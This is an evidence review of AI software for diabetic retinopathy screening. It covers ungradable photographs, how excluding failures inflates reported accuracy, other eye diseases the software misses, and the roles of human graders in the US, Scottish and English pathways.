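The researchers also suspect that cataracts caused false alarms, because they report a sensitivity of 99.6% and a specificity of only 64.7% for any retinopathy. Those figures appear to be swapped. Graders found retinopathy in 189 eyes and the software flagged only 124, so it cannot have detected more than 66% of the affected eyes. If the figures are swapped, the software raised very few false alarms but missed about a third of the eyes with retinopathy.

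Krogh, Ørskov and colleagues (2026), in *The diagnostic accuracy of AI-assisted diabetic retinopathy screening in primary care*, tested RetinaLyze at ten Danish general practices. Practice staff photographed people with type 2 diabetes without pupil-dilating drops, and 183 of them later had a full screening at an eye clinic. RetinaLyze can return a grey result for poor quality, but it never did, although two image-quality specialists judged 68 of the photographs (18.6%) ungradable. That share is probably lower than in a normal clinic, because the study excluded people over 70.

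The accuracy analysis included 62 of the poor photographs. Comparing the study's results with and without them shows that RetinaLyze called 58 of the 62 clear, including two from eyes with retinopathy. It flagged the other four, or 6%, compared with 15% of the readable photographs. This is probably because RetinaLyze counts red lesions, and a photograph too blurred to show any gives a count of zero, the same as a healthy eye.

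Leaving out the poor photographs raised sensitivity from 73.7% to 80.0%, but the full analysis had only 19 diseased eyes and the smaller one 15, so the change could easily be due to chance. The 58 clear results are therefore the stronger evidence.

Staff were instructed to judge the quality of each photograph themselves before running the software. But the camera displayed each picture for just two seconds, and some staff relied on the software's check instead. The researchers had told them it would detect poor photographs.

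A quality check can also be too lenient, as with RetCAD's cut-off of 25 out of 100. Poschkamp and colleagues asked an ophthalmologist to rate photographs of 260 eyes, and those rated uninterpretable had an average RetCAD score of 32, so many of them would pass. In the whole study, RetCAD recommended rejecting photographs from 120 patients and IDx-DR rejected 438 patients, while an ophthalmologist who read the photographs could not grade about 400. IDx-DR's high rejection rate at this hospital was therefore close to the ophthalmologist's and reflected poor photographs.

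### What an unreadable photograph can hide

Most people with ungradable photographs do not have serious retinopathy. In the Scottish study, 3,567 people had ungradable images when first screened. At their next screening, 61.6% had no retinopathy, 10.0% had some, and 28.4% still had ungradable images.

The evidence is mixed on whether serious disease is more common in people with ungradable images. In the handheld-camera study, 3.9% of the ungradable images came from eyes with moderate or worse retinopathy, slightly below the 5.0% among all participants. The American screening programme checked the records of 799 people who had an eye examination with widened pupils within a year of an ungradable result. Of these, 2.6% had proliferative retinopathy and 2.9% had macular oedema. The researchers concluded that sight-threatening disease was not substantially more common than in other patients.

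The German hospital's results suggest the opposite. Its ophthalmologists found more-than-mild retinopathy in 130 of the 571 people for whom IDx-DR gave no result (23%), compared with 183 of the 1,145 it could analyse (16%). These patients attended a specialist centre and had lived with diabetes for 17 years on average, so the higher rate there is not surprising. A service that treats people with long-standing diabetes should expect more disease among those whose photographs can't be analysed than one that screens new patients.

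Referring patients with ungradable images can be worthwhile even when they have no retinopathy. In the handheld-camera study, 37 of the eyes with ungradable images needed urgent cataract surgery.

### How leaving out failures improves the reported accuracy

Researchers often calculate accuracy only for people whose photographs the software could analyse. At the German hospital, this gave IDx-DR a sensitivity of 90.2%. When Poschkamp and colleagues included everyone, sensitivity fell to 52.7%. Neither figure describes a service that refers people without a result, but researchers could easily calculate that too.

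| How to count the 571 people without a result | Sensitivity | Specificity |
|---|---|---|
| Leave them out | 90.2% (165 of 183) | 83.0% (798 of 962) |
| Count them as wrong results | 52.7% (165 of 313) | 56.9% (798 of 1,403) |
| Refer them all | 94.2% (295 of 313) | 56.9% (798 of 1,403) |

(The counts follow from the published figures. Of the 571 people, 98 had no photographs, 35 had an incomplete set and 438 had photographs that IDx-DR rejected.)

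Referring everyone without a result is safe, since the service then misses only the 18 people whom IDx-DR wrongly cleared. However, it sends 900 of 1,716 patients to an ophthalmologist, and about two-thirds of them don't have more-than-mild disease. The software still removes nearly half of the examinations, but this is much less than a buyer would expect from the top row of the table alone.

In Liberia, Sam and colleagues photographed, or tried to photograph, 1,589 adults, but calculated accuracy only for the 1,198 with at least one gradable eye. Of the other 391, 232 had dense cataracts or other eye conditions that prevented an adequate picture, and 159 had no gradable eye for other reasons. Those 159 were 11.7% of the people left after excluding the 232. Among people with known diabetes in that remaining group, 35% (28 of 80) had no gradable eye, so the published accuracy leaves out many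 of the people the test is for.

One person with an ungradable photograph turned out to have referable retinopathy when examined at the eye clinic. There may have been others, since only 218 of the 739 people referred to the clinic attended. The researchers acknowledge that their figures don't describe the whole screening pathway.

Exclusions can also happen before a study starts. *Real time diabetic retinopathy screening by deep learning*, the later trial of Google's system in Thailand, did not enrol people if staff could not photograph either eye. Such a study can measure how well the software reads a photograph, but not what share of a clinic's patients will go home with a result.

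### What helps

The easiest remedy is to retake the photograph before the patient leaves. This works for blinks, poor focus and a missing field, provided that the operator or the software notices the problem in time. The Danish staff waited at least 20 seconds between photographs so that the pupils could recover from the flash. Retaking the photograph does little to help when the patient has a cataract. In Liberia, operators made up to two more attempts whenever the camera's software rated a photograph as insufficient, and graders still found more than a quarter of the photographs ungradable.

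Darkness helps because pupils widen naturally. Researchers in India initially found 26% of their photographs ungradable because of sunlight and power problems. That share fell to 4.4% after they sealed the windows, had patients sit in the dark for at least two minutes, and improved the seating and equipment. They made these changes together, so the effect of the dark room alone is unknown, but it is inexpensive to try.

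The evidence for pupil-widening drops is stronger. Poschkamp and colleagues cite an American study in which graders found 2.5% of photographs ungradable when staff used drops routinely, and 16.2% when staff used them only if they could not get a picture otherwise. In IDx-DR's trial, where operators could use drops if needed, about 96% of people got a result. The same product analysed only two-thirds of patients at the German hospital, which did not use drops. The patients also differed, but the gap is large enough to make never using drops hard to defend in an older population. Using drops only when the first photographs fail spares most patients the blurred vision they cause.

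Operators also need practice. At Temple University in Philadelphia, photographs from nine primary care sites were three times as likely to be unusable as those from two eye clinics, according to MDedge's *Study of AI for Retina Disease Finds Many Unusable Images*. The Indian researchers report that agreement between the software and the graders about image quality rose from zero to 0.74 over the study (1 is perfect agreement), and they credit the operator's growing skill. This is weak evidence because agreement about image quality doesn't measure the quality itself, and the study's overall score of 0.69 doesn't match its own counts, which give about 0.14.

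Better cameras can reduce the number of ungradable images, but staff need practice using them. *Comparison of Standard 7-Field, Clarus, and Optos Ultrawidefield Imaging Systems* found 5.2% of standard image sets ungradable, compared with 2.1% and 1.0% for the same part of the retina on two wide-field cameras. An earlier study by the same group had found nearly 25% of the Optos images ungradable. The researchers think experience with the camera could explain the improvement, although the earlier study also covered several centres and patients with more advanced disease. In the United States, the AI software's label would also have to list the new camera.

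Rudnicka and colleagues tested a rule that also flagged anyone who scored 6/12 or worse on a letter chart. A person with 6/12 eyesight has to be six metres away to read what someone with normal sight can read from 12. Under this rule, the range of sensitivities across the eight products rose from 83.7–98.7% to 87–99%. It also gave graders more work, as the lowest screen-positive rate rose from 23% to 35%. The rule should also catch some people with poor photographs, because a cataract that clouds the camera's view often clouds the patient's too.

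In Scotland, 28.4% of people whose photographs were ungradable still had ungradable photographs at their next screening, which suggests that some people will never have one good enough to grade. Scottish and English services then offer a slit lamp examination. If every ungradable visit in north-east London led to a slit lamp examination, the programme would need about 2,800 of these examinations a year, whichever software it used to grade the other visits.

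## What can the systems miss when the eye shows something unusual?

A retinopathy system can miss glaucoma, macular degeneration or a tumour even in a sharp photograph, because its makers trained it to find only retinopathy. It can also miss new vessels in an eye with few other signs of diabetes, bleeding beyond the edge of the picture, and macular swelling that a flat photograph doesn't show. Human graders can miss the last two as well, since they read the same photographs. The clearest loss from replacing graders is in finding other eye diseases, which graders in England pass on for referral but software built only for retinopathy can't report.

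### Other diseases in the same photographs

Other eye disease is common among people who come for diabetic screening. *Implementation and sustainment of a statewide telemedicine diabetic retinopathy screening network* describes American clinics for people with poor access to care, where 11.5% of 10,540 adequate examinations showed findings not specific to diabetes. Signs of glaucoma appeared in 268 examinations, compared with 104 for proliferative retinopathy.

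The share depends heavily on what researchers count. *Findings from a Statewide Teleretina Diabetic Retinopathy Screening Program in Arkansas* reports 38.1% of 645 patients, but that figure includes 71 people with hypertensive retinopathy (damage from high blood pressure), 67 with cataracts, and 14 with a choroidal naevus, a mole-like growth at the back of the eye that occasionally becomes cancerous.

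Many of these findings are only suspicions, but some lead to treatment. In *Screening for diabetic retinopathy at a health centre in South Africa*, an optometrist referred 79 people to an ophthalmologist, and the researchers learned the outcomes for 25 of them. Eleven had glaucoma, seven had cataracts and seven had retinopathy. Two of the people with glaucoma had it severely enough to need immediate treatment.

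### Which of them set off a retinopathy system

Software is more likely to flag another disease if it looks like retinopathy. A blocked retinal vein, for example, causes haemorrhages, which retinopathy systems are designed to detect. In a New Zealand trial with 900 patients, *A multi-centre prospective evaluation of THEIA™ to detect diabetic retinopathy*, the software classed all three patients with a blocked vein as referable, although it could not identify the disease.

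Martin, Cook and colleagues (2024), in *Ocular biomarkers*, looked for this effect in people with high blood pressure at a hospital clinic in Perth, Australia. They ran three commercial products on one photograph from each of 433 people. At least one product reported diabetic retinopathy in 29 people who did not have diabetes, and two retinal specialists found something clinically useful in 28 of them. Most had hypertensive retinopathy, and five had a blocked vein.

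This is encouraging about the false alarms but leaves the number of misses largely unknown, because the specialists did not grade the 251 photographs that all three products had cleared. The researchers also found that products designed for fewer diseases caught more unexpected ones. The product with a single target flagged 24 of the 29 people, RetCAD flagged 13, and a product with three targets flagged eight. The single-target product may just flag more of everything. In an earlier test, only two of the 17 people it flagged had referable retinopathy.

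In *Fundus camera and artificial intelligence for diabetic retinopathy screening*, Dias, Andrade and colleagues (2026) photographed the eyes of 38 residents of a shelter for older people in São Paulo. They compared the findings of EyerMaps, the software for a Brazilian handheld camera, with those of a retinal specialist. The specialist found abnormalities in 70 of the 76 eyes, most often suspected glaucoma or a probable cataract, but no diabetic retinopathy. EyerMaps flagged 18 of the 70 abnormal eyes and missed the other 52. It also flagged four of the six normal eyes.

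The paper suggests that the software could still help to prioritise patients, since 82% of the eyes it flagged were abnormal. But 92% of all the eyes were abnormal, so choosing eyes at random would have done better. Only six eyes were normal, too few to show much about false alarms, and only 15 residents had confirmed diabetes. Dias and colleagues also acknowledge that the comparison is outside the software's intended use. The comparison does show that an all-clear from a retinopathy system is no evidence of a healthy eye.

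The much larger London comparison was not designed to answer this question. *Supplementary appendix* (Rudnicka, Shakespeare and Chambers, 2025) lists the outputs that the researchers requested from each manufacturer, and none covers other eye diseases. The appendix does trace some referable cases that the software missed in people with good eyesight. Depending on the product, the programme had sent between 0 and 12 of these people to hospital for a non-diabetic condition, but all of them also had referable retinopathy. The figures leave out people whose only problem was another disease, who have the most to lose if no grader looks at their photographs.

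### Why the software gives no warning

A network that sorts photographs into "refer" and "do not refer" must put a photograph of a tumour into one of those groups. Developers could add a category for tumours, but they would need enough examples to train the network, and examples of rare diseases are scarce.

The network's score does not show that a photograph is unfamiliar. During training, the network learns a boundary between photographs with and without referable retinopathy, and a score near the middle means that a photograph lies close to that boundary. An unfamiliar photograph can lie far from both the boundary and every training example, so it may receive a confident "no disease" score. *Leveraging uncertainty information from deep neural networks for disease detection* explains that even methods designed to measure a network's uncertainty can fail here, because they mainly identify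 photographs close to the boundary.

Some researchers therefore train a separate detector for unfamiliar images. *Distributional Shifts in Automated Diabetic Retinopathy Screening* (2021) reports that one such detector flagged 98% to 100% of pictures that did not show a retina, but only 17% to 35% of the retinal photographs from two outside collections. It may not need to flag those photographs, since a retinopathy system may read another hospital's images well. But a small tumour could be harder to detect than a change of camera, because it alters only one patch of the picture.

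Han, Li and colleagues (2021), in *Application of an Anomaly Detection Model to Screen for Ocular Diseases*, trained a model only on normal photographs so that it could flag anything that departed from them. This avoids the need for examples of every disease, but healthy eyes vary too. In the test categories of *MARVEL* (2026), a recent method for recognising unfamiliar images, the "unknown" group includes a blocked central retinal artery, which is an emergency, alongside tilted optic discs and winding blood vessels, which are often harmless. A detector that flagged all of them equally would send many healthy people to a specialist.

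A third option is to add a general "diseased" output to a network that also names particular diseases. *Detection of multiple retinal diseases in ultra-widefield fundus images using deep learning* (2022) tested this on 21 photographs of blocked retinal arteries, a condition left out of the training. The network sometimes gave a high "diseased" score even when none of its seven named diseases fitted. However, ten of the 21 photographs also showed another disease, so only 11 tested the network on blocked arteries alone.

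It is unclear whether any retinopathy product on sale uses a detector for unfamiliar disease. Manufacturers describe checks for image quality, and the London researchers also asked them to identify pictures that were not of the retina. A sharp, well-centred retinal photograph showing a tumour would pass both checks.

### A suspicious optic disc in the English pathway

Suppose a woman with diabetes has no retinopathy, but one of her optic discs looks hollowed out, which can be a sign of glaucoma. At present, a primary grader looks at her photographs. If the grader notices the disc, the photographs go straight to the referral outcome grader, who can refer her.

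Whether the screening service refers her directly to hospital depends partly on where she lives. PHE Screening's guidance on hospital referrals places non-diabetic findings outside the programme's scope, but local services may refer people directly if they have a written procedure and tell the GP. They have to check that a patient referred for retinopathy reaches the hospital, but they do not have to do this for her. She stays on the list for routine diabetic screening.

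Under the 2024 proposal in the UK National Screening Committee's review, if the software cleared her photographs and they fell outside the random 10% sample, she would receive a normal result and an invitation to return in one or two years. Her GP would hear nothing about the disc. An optometrist might find the problem if she went for an ordinary sight test.

If a patient has an unusual optic disc but no retinopathy, the chance that a person looks at her photographs depends on how often the product raises false alarms. In London, MONA flagged 4.3% of people without retinopathy, EyeArt 26.4% and NEC 61.4%. If the shape of her disc made no difference to the software, and graders re-read 10% of the photographs it didn't flag, the chance that anyone would look at hers would be about 14% with MONA, 34% with EyeArt and 65% with NEC. At present, graders look at every patient's photographs, though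 they may not notice the disc. A product that is better at recognising eyes without retinopathy therefore gives graders fewer chances to find other problems. This is no reason to buy an inaccurate product, but estimates of workload savings should include those lost chances.

### New vessels on their own, and laser scars

The London results also show that proliferative retinopathy is easier to miss when the person does not have maculopathy as well. The products flagged 98.2% to 100% of proliferative cases with maculopathy, but only 92.5% to 98.9% of those without it. MONA missed about six of the 1,152 people with both conditions and about 57 of the 826 with proliferative disease alone. This is probably because maculopathy adds exudates or microaneurysms near the centre of the picture that the software can detect, while proliferative disease alone may appear only as a few fine new vessels in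 an otherwise clean retina.

These percentages combine active new vessels with stable, treated disease. Someone whose active disease is missed can lose their sight, while a person with stable disease is usually already under surveillance. MONA missed 16 people with proliferative disease who still had good eyesight and whom the programme had urgently referred. The published counts do not show how many of the other proliferative cases it missed were stable.

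Laser treatment leaves permanent scars on the retina, and there is little evidence on how well the software reads treated eyes. Researchers tend to exclude them. Karabeg and colleagues left out the one laser-treated eye in their Oslo study, and Eyenuk left out treated eyes in its American camera study. NHS Scotland (2025) lists laser scars as a "coincidental finding" for graders to record. Until someone tests a large group of treated eyes separately, services have good reason to keep people reading them.

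### Disease outside the frame

*Comparison of early diabetic retinopathy staging in asymptomatic patients* tested how much IDx-DR misses because its photographs leave out the outer retina. It compared the software's results with human grading of ultra-widefield pictures, which reach the far edge of the retina. The wider view revealed a more severe stage in only one of 54 patients, who had a single haemorrhage in the outer retina.

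That is reassuring for people without symptoms, though one case in 54 is compatible with a true rate of up to about 10%. The study provides less evidence about people with advanced disease, who are more likely to have peripheral damage that matters, and none about peripheral tumours or retinal tears.

Bringing back the primary grader would not solve this problem, because a human cannot see beyond the edge of the photograph either. A camera with a wider field of view might solve it, but only if the software can analyse its photographs. In Oslo, Karabeg and colleagues had to exclude 25 people because EyeArt could not analyse their widefield photographs.

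### Macular swelling

Software and people both struggle to find macular swelling in flat photographs. Abràmoff and colleagues reported that even with stereoscopic photographs, expert readers in the American IDx-DR trial missed most of the central swelling that OCT found. According to *Progress of Imaging in Diabetic Retinopathy*, the lack of depth in flat photographs may also make it harder to see the scar tissue that grows in proliferative disease.

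Software can also miss signs of swelling that people find. In Punjab, it detected only 26.5% of macular oedema. The products in London did much better, but the weakest still missed about a fifth of cases of background retinopathy with maculopathy.

The English pathway uses OCT to correct false alarms. PHE Screening requires a scan before a hospital decides how to manage someone referred for maculopathy. But OCT cannot catch a missed case if the person is never scanned, and graders and software may both have no grounds to refer someone whose macula is swollen but has no exudates or haemorrhages.

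Giving everyone an OCT scan at the screening visit would address this more directly. *Application of artificial intelligence-based dual-modality analysis* describes a Chinese test of software that read photographs and OCT scans together in 600 people with diabetes. The software found 44 of the 45 people with referable retinopathy and wrongly flagged nine others. The paper presents the combination as better than either test alone, but these figures don't show how many extra cases of swelling the scans found. Scanning everyone would need more equipment and money. NHS England does not currently fund OCT as part of screening, according to *Diabetic eye screening surveillance pathways*, so local services must arrange and pay for it separately.

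### What a letter chart adds

English screening staff already test each person's eyesight, and the results can help detect disease. When Rudnicka and colleagues also flagged anyone with eyesight of 6/12 or worse, detection of background retinopathy with maculopathy rose from 79.5–98.3% to 83.6–98.7% across the eight products.

The gain for referable disease as a whole was largest for the products that had missed most, but so was the increase in workload.

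| Product | Referable disease found, software alone | With the eyesight rule | All visits flagged, software alone | With the eyesight rule | Extra visits to grade per extra case |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NEC | 98.7% | 99.0% | 73.5% | 76.8% | About 90 |
| EyeArt | 98.2% | 98.7% | 48.5% | 53.9% | About 90 |
| EyeCheckup AI | 95.8% | 96.8% | 64.9% | 69.8% | 40 |
| OphtAI | 89.8% | 92.4% | 34.1% | 43.7% | 30 |
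| DRISTi | 87.2% | 89.5% | 49.8% | 56.0% | 22 |
| Remidio | 87.0% | 90.0% | 28.3% | 38.7% | 29 |
| MONA | 84.2% | 88.1% | 22.8% | 35.1% | 26 |
| Retmarker | 83.7% | 86.9% | 32.7% | 41.8% | 23 |

(The last column is an estimate from the published percentages. Rounding makes the first two figures especially uncertain.)

With MONA, the rule would have sent human graders about 24,800 more visits and found about 950 more referable cases. It would also have caught roughly 2,400 more visits with ungradable photographs, so the extra grading would have achieved more than the table suggests. The benefit was greatest among people aged 75 and over, where MONA's detection of referable disease rose from 76.2% to 88.9%. But the share of people in that age group who were flagged despite having no referable disease also rose, from 16.9% to 46.6%.

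Part of the improvement comes from how England defines maculopathy. Microaneurysms near the centre of the macula count as maculopathy only when eyesight has dropped, so the chart supplies information that the reference standard already uses. This doesn't make the rule less useful in England, but a programme with a different definition might gain less from it.

Poor eyesight can also be a sign of a cataract or macular degeneration. It is unreliable for detecting early glaucoma, which usually spares central vision, or new vessels that have not yet bled. The rule would not have caught the urgent cases that the London products missed in people with good eyesight, nearly all of whom had proliferative disease.

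### Would people, or broader software, do better?

People miss other eye diseases too, and even specialists disagree about them. In *Evaluating an AI-assisted triage workflow for retinal diseases*, three specialists labelled 6,904 photographs. Each pair of specialists disagreed about diabetic retinopathy in 85 to 158 photographs and about macular degeneration in 423 to 803. Nobody has published a large comparison of English primary graders and retinopathy software on non-diabetic findings, so the number of useful referrals that would disappear is unknown.

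Human graders sometimes refer patients for another disease, and a health service has to consider whether patients would lose those referrals if software replaced the graders. Supporters of automated grading can also fairly point out that diabetic screening exists to find retinopathy, so it would be unreasonable to judge a retinopathy test by its ability to find glaucoma. But experts consulted by NICE, the body that advises the NHS on treatments and technology, wanted tests of whether systems can identify all major eye diseases (NICE's *Expert comments*).

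One way to catch diseases other than retinopathy is to use software that screens for several. *Clinical validation of artificial intelligence algorithms* tested UPRETINA, which looks for retinopathy, macular degeneration, glaucoma damage, naevi and a membrane on the retina's surface. For macular degeneration, UPRETINA's sensitivity was 94.9% and its specificity was 94.4%. In *Implementing and evaluating a fully functional AI-enabled model*, a German pilot of a system for three diseases, the software detected macular degeneration in 26 of the 29 people who had it.

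However, screening for each additional disease adds false alarms. Glaucoma software in *Evaluating real-world performance of an automated offline glaucoma AI* had a sensitivity of 91.4% and a specificity of 94.1%, but three-quarters of the people tested had definite or suspected glaucoma. In *UK Biobank retinal imaging grading*, photographs suggested glaucoma in only 3.2% of participants. At that rate, the same software would correctly flag about 29 people per 1,000 and wrongly flag about 57.

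Software that screens for more than diabetic retinopathy also leaves rarer diseases largely uncovered. The system in *Application effect of an artificial intelligence-based fundus screening system* had five categories besides diabetic retinopathy and normal eyes, including a catch-all for "other abnormalities". The reference standard put 102 cases in the catch-all, but the software put only 17 there, so it failed to recognise at least 85 of the 102 as "other" disease.

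## Which tasks do human graders and clinicians still carry out?

When the software is used autonomously in the United States, people take the photographs, pass on its result, and examine and treat the patients it refers. In Scotland, people also read the sets of photographs that the software flags, and in England they read every set. Specialists decide on treatment in all three countries. The evidence for keeping people is much stronger for some of these tasks than for others. Human graders are good at rejecting false alarms, but they can't find cases that the software doesn't send them.

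### Who does each task

| Task | United States, autonomous use | Scotland | England |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read every set of photographs | Software | Software (iGradingM) | Primary grader |
| Read the flagged sets | Nobody; the patient goes straight to an eye specialist | Level 1 grader, then level 2 | Secondary grader |
| Decide difficult or disputed cases | Eye specialist, at the examination | Level 3 grader | Arbitration grader |
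| Follow up failed photographs | Eye specialist examines the patient | Programme arranges another type of examination | Referral outcome grader chooses the next step |
| Confirm the referral | Clinic passes on the software's result | Level 3 grader | Referral outcome grader |
| Treat the patient | Ophthalmologist | Ophthalmologist | Ophthalmologist |

*Artificial intelligence in retinal care* (Hanhart, Celi and colleagues, 2026) describes the American model. A medical assistant takes the photographs, the software writes the report, and a primary care clinician without specialist eye training passes it on. People with a negative result, perhaps 85% to 90% of those screened, do not see a retinal specialist.

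Scotland has used automated grading since 2011, according to *Generating evidence to support the role of AI in diabetic eye screening* (Macdonald, Zhelev and colleagues, 2025). The UK National Screening Committee's 2026 review describes three levels of human grading that follow the automated step. Level 1 graders read the image sets flagged by the automated system, iGradingM, and pass on those they also consider abnormal or ungradable. Level 2 graders pass on anything that shows maculopathy or more than mild retinopathy, and level 3 graders decide those cases. A false alarm can therefore end after one human reading, while a serious case gets three. *Artificial Intelligence and Corneal Confocal Microscopy* reports a reduction in manual grading of more than 35%.

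Portugal also uses software as its primary grader. The British review mentions this only briefly and does not identify who reads the image sets that the software flags there.

Most of the people who read the photographs are not doctors, so "clinician review" is a loose name for much of this work. *Diabetic eye screening diploma for health screeners rules of combination* requires trainees in England to complete at least 200 supervised gradings and three monthly test sets before they grade alone. The clinical lead of the local service must also judge whether each trainee is competent.

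Human graders and software handle poor photographs differently, and accuracy figures don't show this difference. In England, if a grader can see maculopathy, pre-proliferative disease or active new vessels in an inadequate set of images, the programme records the disease instead of a failed test (*Diabetic eye screening guidance when adequate images cannot be taken*). The Scottish rules in Gavin's guidance are similar. IDx-DR checks image quality first and does not look for disease in a set that fails. This would matter little under triage, since a person reads the failed sets anyway. Under autonomous use, someone with new vessels visible in a blurred photograph gets a result of "insufficient quality", so the specialist can't tell from the result how urgent the case is.

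In England, if the photographs show no referable disease but remain inadequate, the referral outcome grader can order new ones, arrange a slit lamp examination, refer the patient to hospital, or exclude an eye that staff cannot photograph.

### How accurate are the human graders?

Primary graders in north-east London identified 94.6% of referable cases. According to the UK National Screening Committee's review, their sensitivity ranged from 93.5% to 95.3% across ethnic groups and from 92.1% to 95.7% across age groups. Their sensitivity varied less between groups than that of several AI products, although the comparison favours the graders because their grades often became the reference standard.

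The English standard of 85% is a minimum, and a lower figure triggers a warning. The London graders stayed well above it in every age group, although their sensitivity was lower in older patients. Sensitivity ranged from 92.7% to 96.4% for pre-proliferative disease and from 94.5% to 100% for proliferative disease (active and treated cases combined).

OphtAI, DRISTi and Remidio also exceeded 85% for referable disease, so their makers could reasonably ask why software must do better than the minimum for human graders. Whether it must depends on how it will be used. A service that wants to replace its graders needs to compare the software with how well those graders actually perform. For a clinic with no graders, 85% might be a great improvement.

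A 2024 test in Scotland ran the iGradingM software on 743 difficult quality-assurance images. Scottish graders had also read these images, assigning more than 46,000 individual grades. A panel of ophthalmologists judged 583 of the images abnormal or ungradable and 160 normal.

| Who read the images | Abnormal or ungradable images found, of 583 | False alarms, of 160 |
|---|---|---|
| iGradingM alone | 542 | 61 |
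| iGradingM, then up to three levels of human grading | 541 | 16 |
| One human grader, on average | About 559 | About 40 |

(The last row applies the graders' overall sensitivity of 95.8% and specificity of 75.3% to these 743 images.)

Human graders reviewing the cases iGradingM flagged removed 45 of its 61 false alarms and lost only one true case. They could not catch the 41 cases it had missed. On these images, the combined pathway missed more cases than an average human grader working alone but raised less than half as many false alarms. The test counted even the mildest retinopathy, so a miss is usually much less serious than a missed referral.

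The study behind this test, Fleming, Mellor and colleagues' *Deep learning detection of diabetic retinopathy in Scotland's diabetic eye screening programme*, also describes a deep-learning system that could succeed iGradingM but is not on sale. The team trained it on Scottish photographs and tested it on about 950,000 past screening episodes. Human graders would still have had to read 43.8% of the episodes. The system missed 32,762 episodes with some retinopathy, but only 348 of the 22,948 with referable disease.

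### What the British committee has decided

The UK National Screening Committee, which advises ministers on all the British programmes, does not recommend automated grading, although Scotland has used it for 15 years. The committee considered its first review of automated grading in June 2021 (UK National Screening Committee, *Major programme modification*, 2021).

Accounts of that review differ. Macdonald and colleagues, who set out the committee's position in 2025, write that the review found enough evidence to consider certain systems safe and better value than manual grading, and that it asked for more work on social and ethical questions. The 2026 review says that the evidence was insufficient for widespread use, though it supported the safety and cost-effectiveness of one system, EyeArt 2.1. The two accounts are compatible, since good results for one version of one product don't justify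 changing a national programme, but someone who read only the 2025 paper would think England had been much closer to adopting the software.

The 2025 position statement called for three kinds of evidence: accuracy on past photographs, overall and by age, sex and ethnicity; the effect on workflow and workload in a live service; and the wider effect on patients. That year, a panel of interested parties also agreed a specification for software in the English programme, requiring it to be cost-effective and at least as sensitive to sight-threatening disease as current practice.

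The 2026 review judged the evidence against the committee's formal criteria.

| Criterion | Evidence found | Judgement |
|---|---|---|
| A safe, precise test with a suitable threshold (criteria 4 and 5) | 72 articles, of which the reviewers analysed seven in detail | Met for some systems |
| High-quality trials showing that the programme reduces illness (criterion 11) | 11 articles; the four studies analysed in detail compared results before and after a service introduced software | Not met |
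| Value for money (criterion 14) | No British study published since 2020 | Not met |

"Not met" means that evidence is missing, not that researchers found harm or waste. The reviewers also acknowledge that even a large trial might record too few cases of sight loss to show a difference, because British programmes miss few serious cases and retinopathy progresses slowly. They suggest that comparing accuracy could be a reasonable compromise. That seems right, because a strict reading of criterion 11 could exclude software however good it is. The missing evidence on cost is harder to excuse, since researchers could produce it fairly quickly.

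The review recommends an in-service evaluation, in which screening services would use the software on real patients and measure reporting times, referrals, costs and how graders behave when they read images after the software. Suitable systems would need to match primary graders' sensitivity without ethnic or age bias, as EyeArt, EyeCheckup AI and NEC did in the London study. Eight members of the public who advised the reviewers broadly agreed, but worried about the shortage of British data and the large differences between products. They also wanted services to tell patients about the software's benefits and limitations.

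The UK National Screening Committee's consultation on the review closed on 3 August 2026, and the committee does not appear to have published an updated recommendation by early December.

### Filter or replacement

The review suggests testing the software either as a filter before the primary grader or as a replacement for that grader. The choice affects how much work people do and who does it.

| Arrangement | First human readings | Second human readings | Total |
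|---|---|---|---|
| Present English pathway | 201,000 | 75,000 | 277,000 |
| EyeArt as a filter | 108,000 | 61,000 | 169,000 |
| EyeArt as a replacement | None | 108,000 | 108,000 |
| NEC as a filter | 153,000 | 69,000 | 223,000 |
| NEC as a replacement | None | 153,000 | 153,000 |

(These are estimates for the 201,438 London visits. They assume that primary graders' decisions match the final grades and that people re-read 10% of the sets the software clears. They leave out arbitration and referral decisions. Totals may differ because of rounding.)

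Replacing primary graders with EyeArt saves more readings overall than using it as a filter, but it gives secondary graders more work. The filter reduces the work of both groups, so it could be more useful to a service that is short of secondary graders.

Using the software as a filter also adds its misses to those of the primary graders. In London, EyeArt cleared about 12 of the 1,978 visits with proliferative disease, and primary graders failed to record any retinopathy in about 32. If these were all different visits, up to 44 would get no further grading, apart from any caught when cleared sets were re-read. If EyeArt replaced the primary graders, the total missed would be its 12 plus any that secondary graders wrongly dismissed, which the London figures don't include.

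The proposal also doesn't settle what happens when a secondary grader disagrees with the software. At present, an arbitration grader decides when a primary and a secondary grader disagree. In Macdonald and colleagues' diagram of the new pathway, a single secondary grader who finds no referable disease can return a flagged patient to routine screening, but the 2026 review describes the later stages, including arbitration, as unchanged. Sending every disagreement to arbitration would be safer, but EyeArt flagged about 34,800 London visits by people with no retinopathy, which would overload the arbitration graders. Sending only a sample, or only cases with a high score, might be a reasonable compromise.

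### Does the software change what people see?

A grader who knows that software has flagged a photograph may be more likely to find disease in it. Psychologists call this anchoring, the tendency to rely too heavily on information already given. Macdonald and colleagues warn that anchoring could lead secondary graders to accept more false alarms, which would weaken the main safeguard against unnecessary referrals.

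Secondary graders in England don't see the primary grader's decision, and a service could hide the software's result in the same way. But if EyeArt replaced the primary grader, about 90% of the photograph sets in a secondary grader's queue would be there because the software had flagged them, and the service couldn't hide that from the grader.

On the London figures, the share of secondary graders' sets that show referable disease would also fall, from about 30% at present to about 22% with EyeArt as a replacement and 16% with NEC. Graders who reject many false alarms in a row might start to dismiss real cases as well. This would push in the opposite direction from anchoring, and nobody has measured which effect would be stronger in the English pathway.

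The best evidence on how software influences graders comes from Navarre in Spain, where four specially trained GPs read photographs for a hospital's screening programme. From July 2020 they saw advice from the hospital's own software before making each decision. The UK National Screening Committee's review reports results for 19,828 patients before the change and 22,962 after.

When the software advised against referral, the GPs nearly always agreed, scoring between 0.946 and 0.999 on a scale where 1 is complete agreement. When it advised referral, agreement ranged from 0.234 for one GP to 0.866 for another. Unless their patients were very different, whether the software's advice led to a referral depended heavily on which GP was reading. Much of the advice to refer may have been false alarms, so the GP who rejected most of it was not necessarily the worse reader. The high agreement on advice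 against referral could mean that the GPs trusted the software too much or that most of the photographs were normal.

After the change, the GPs referred 13.3% fewer patients to the ophthalmologist for a second reading, yet the share of all patients whom the ophthalmologist called in for an examination rose from 3.08% to 4.65%. A patient referred by a GP was therefore about 1.7 times as likely to need an examination as before, which suggests that the GPs chose better which patients to refer. But the study had no comparison group, the change coincided with the pandemic, and the patients may have differed between the two periods. The study also tested software that assisted GPs, so it can't show how English graders would behave after software had replaced the primary grader.

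### Testing the case for clinician review

People who want to keep clinician review argue that software misses sight-threatening disease and that a trained person reviewing the photographs would catch much of it. They also think the review is worth the extra time and cost, and that someone should be answerable for each result. Each of these claims holds in some services but not others.

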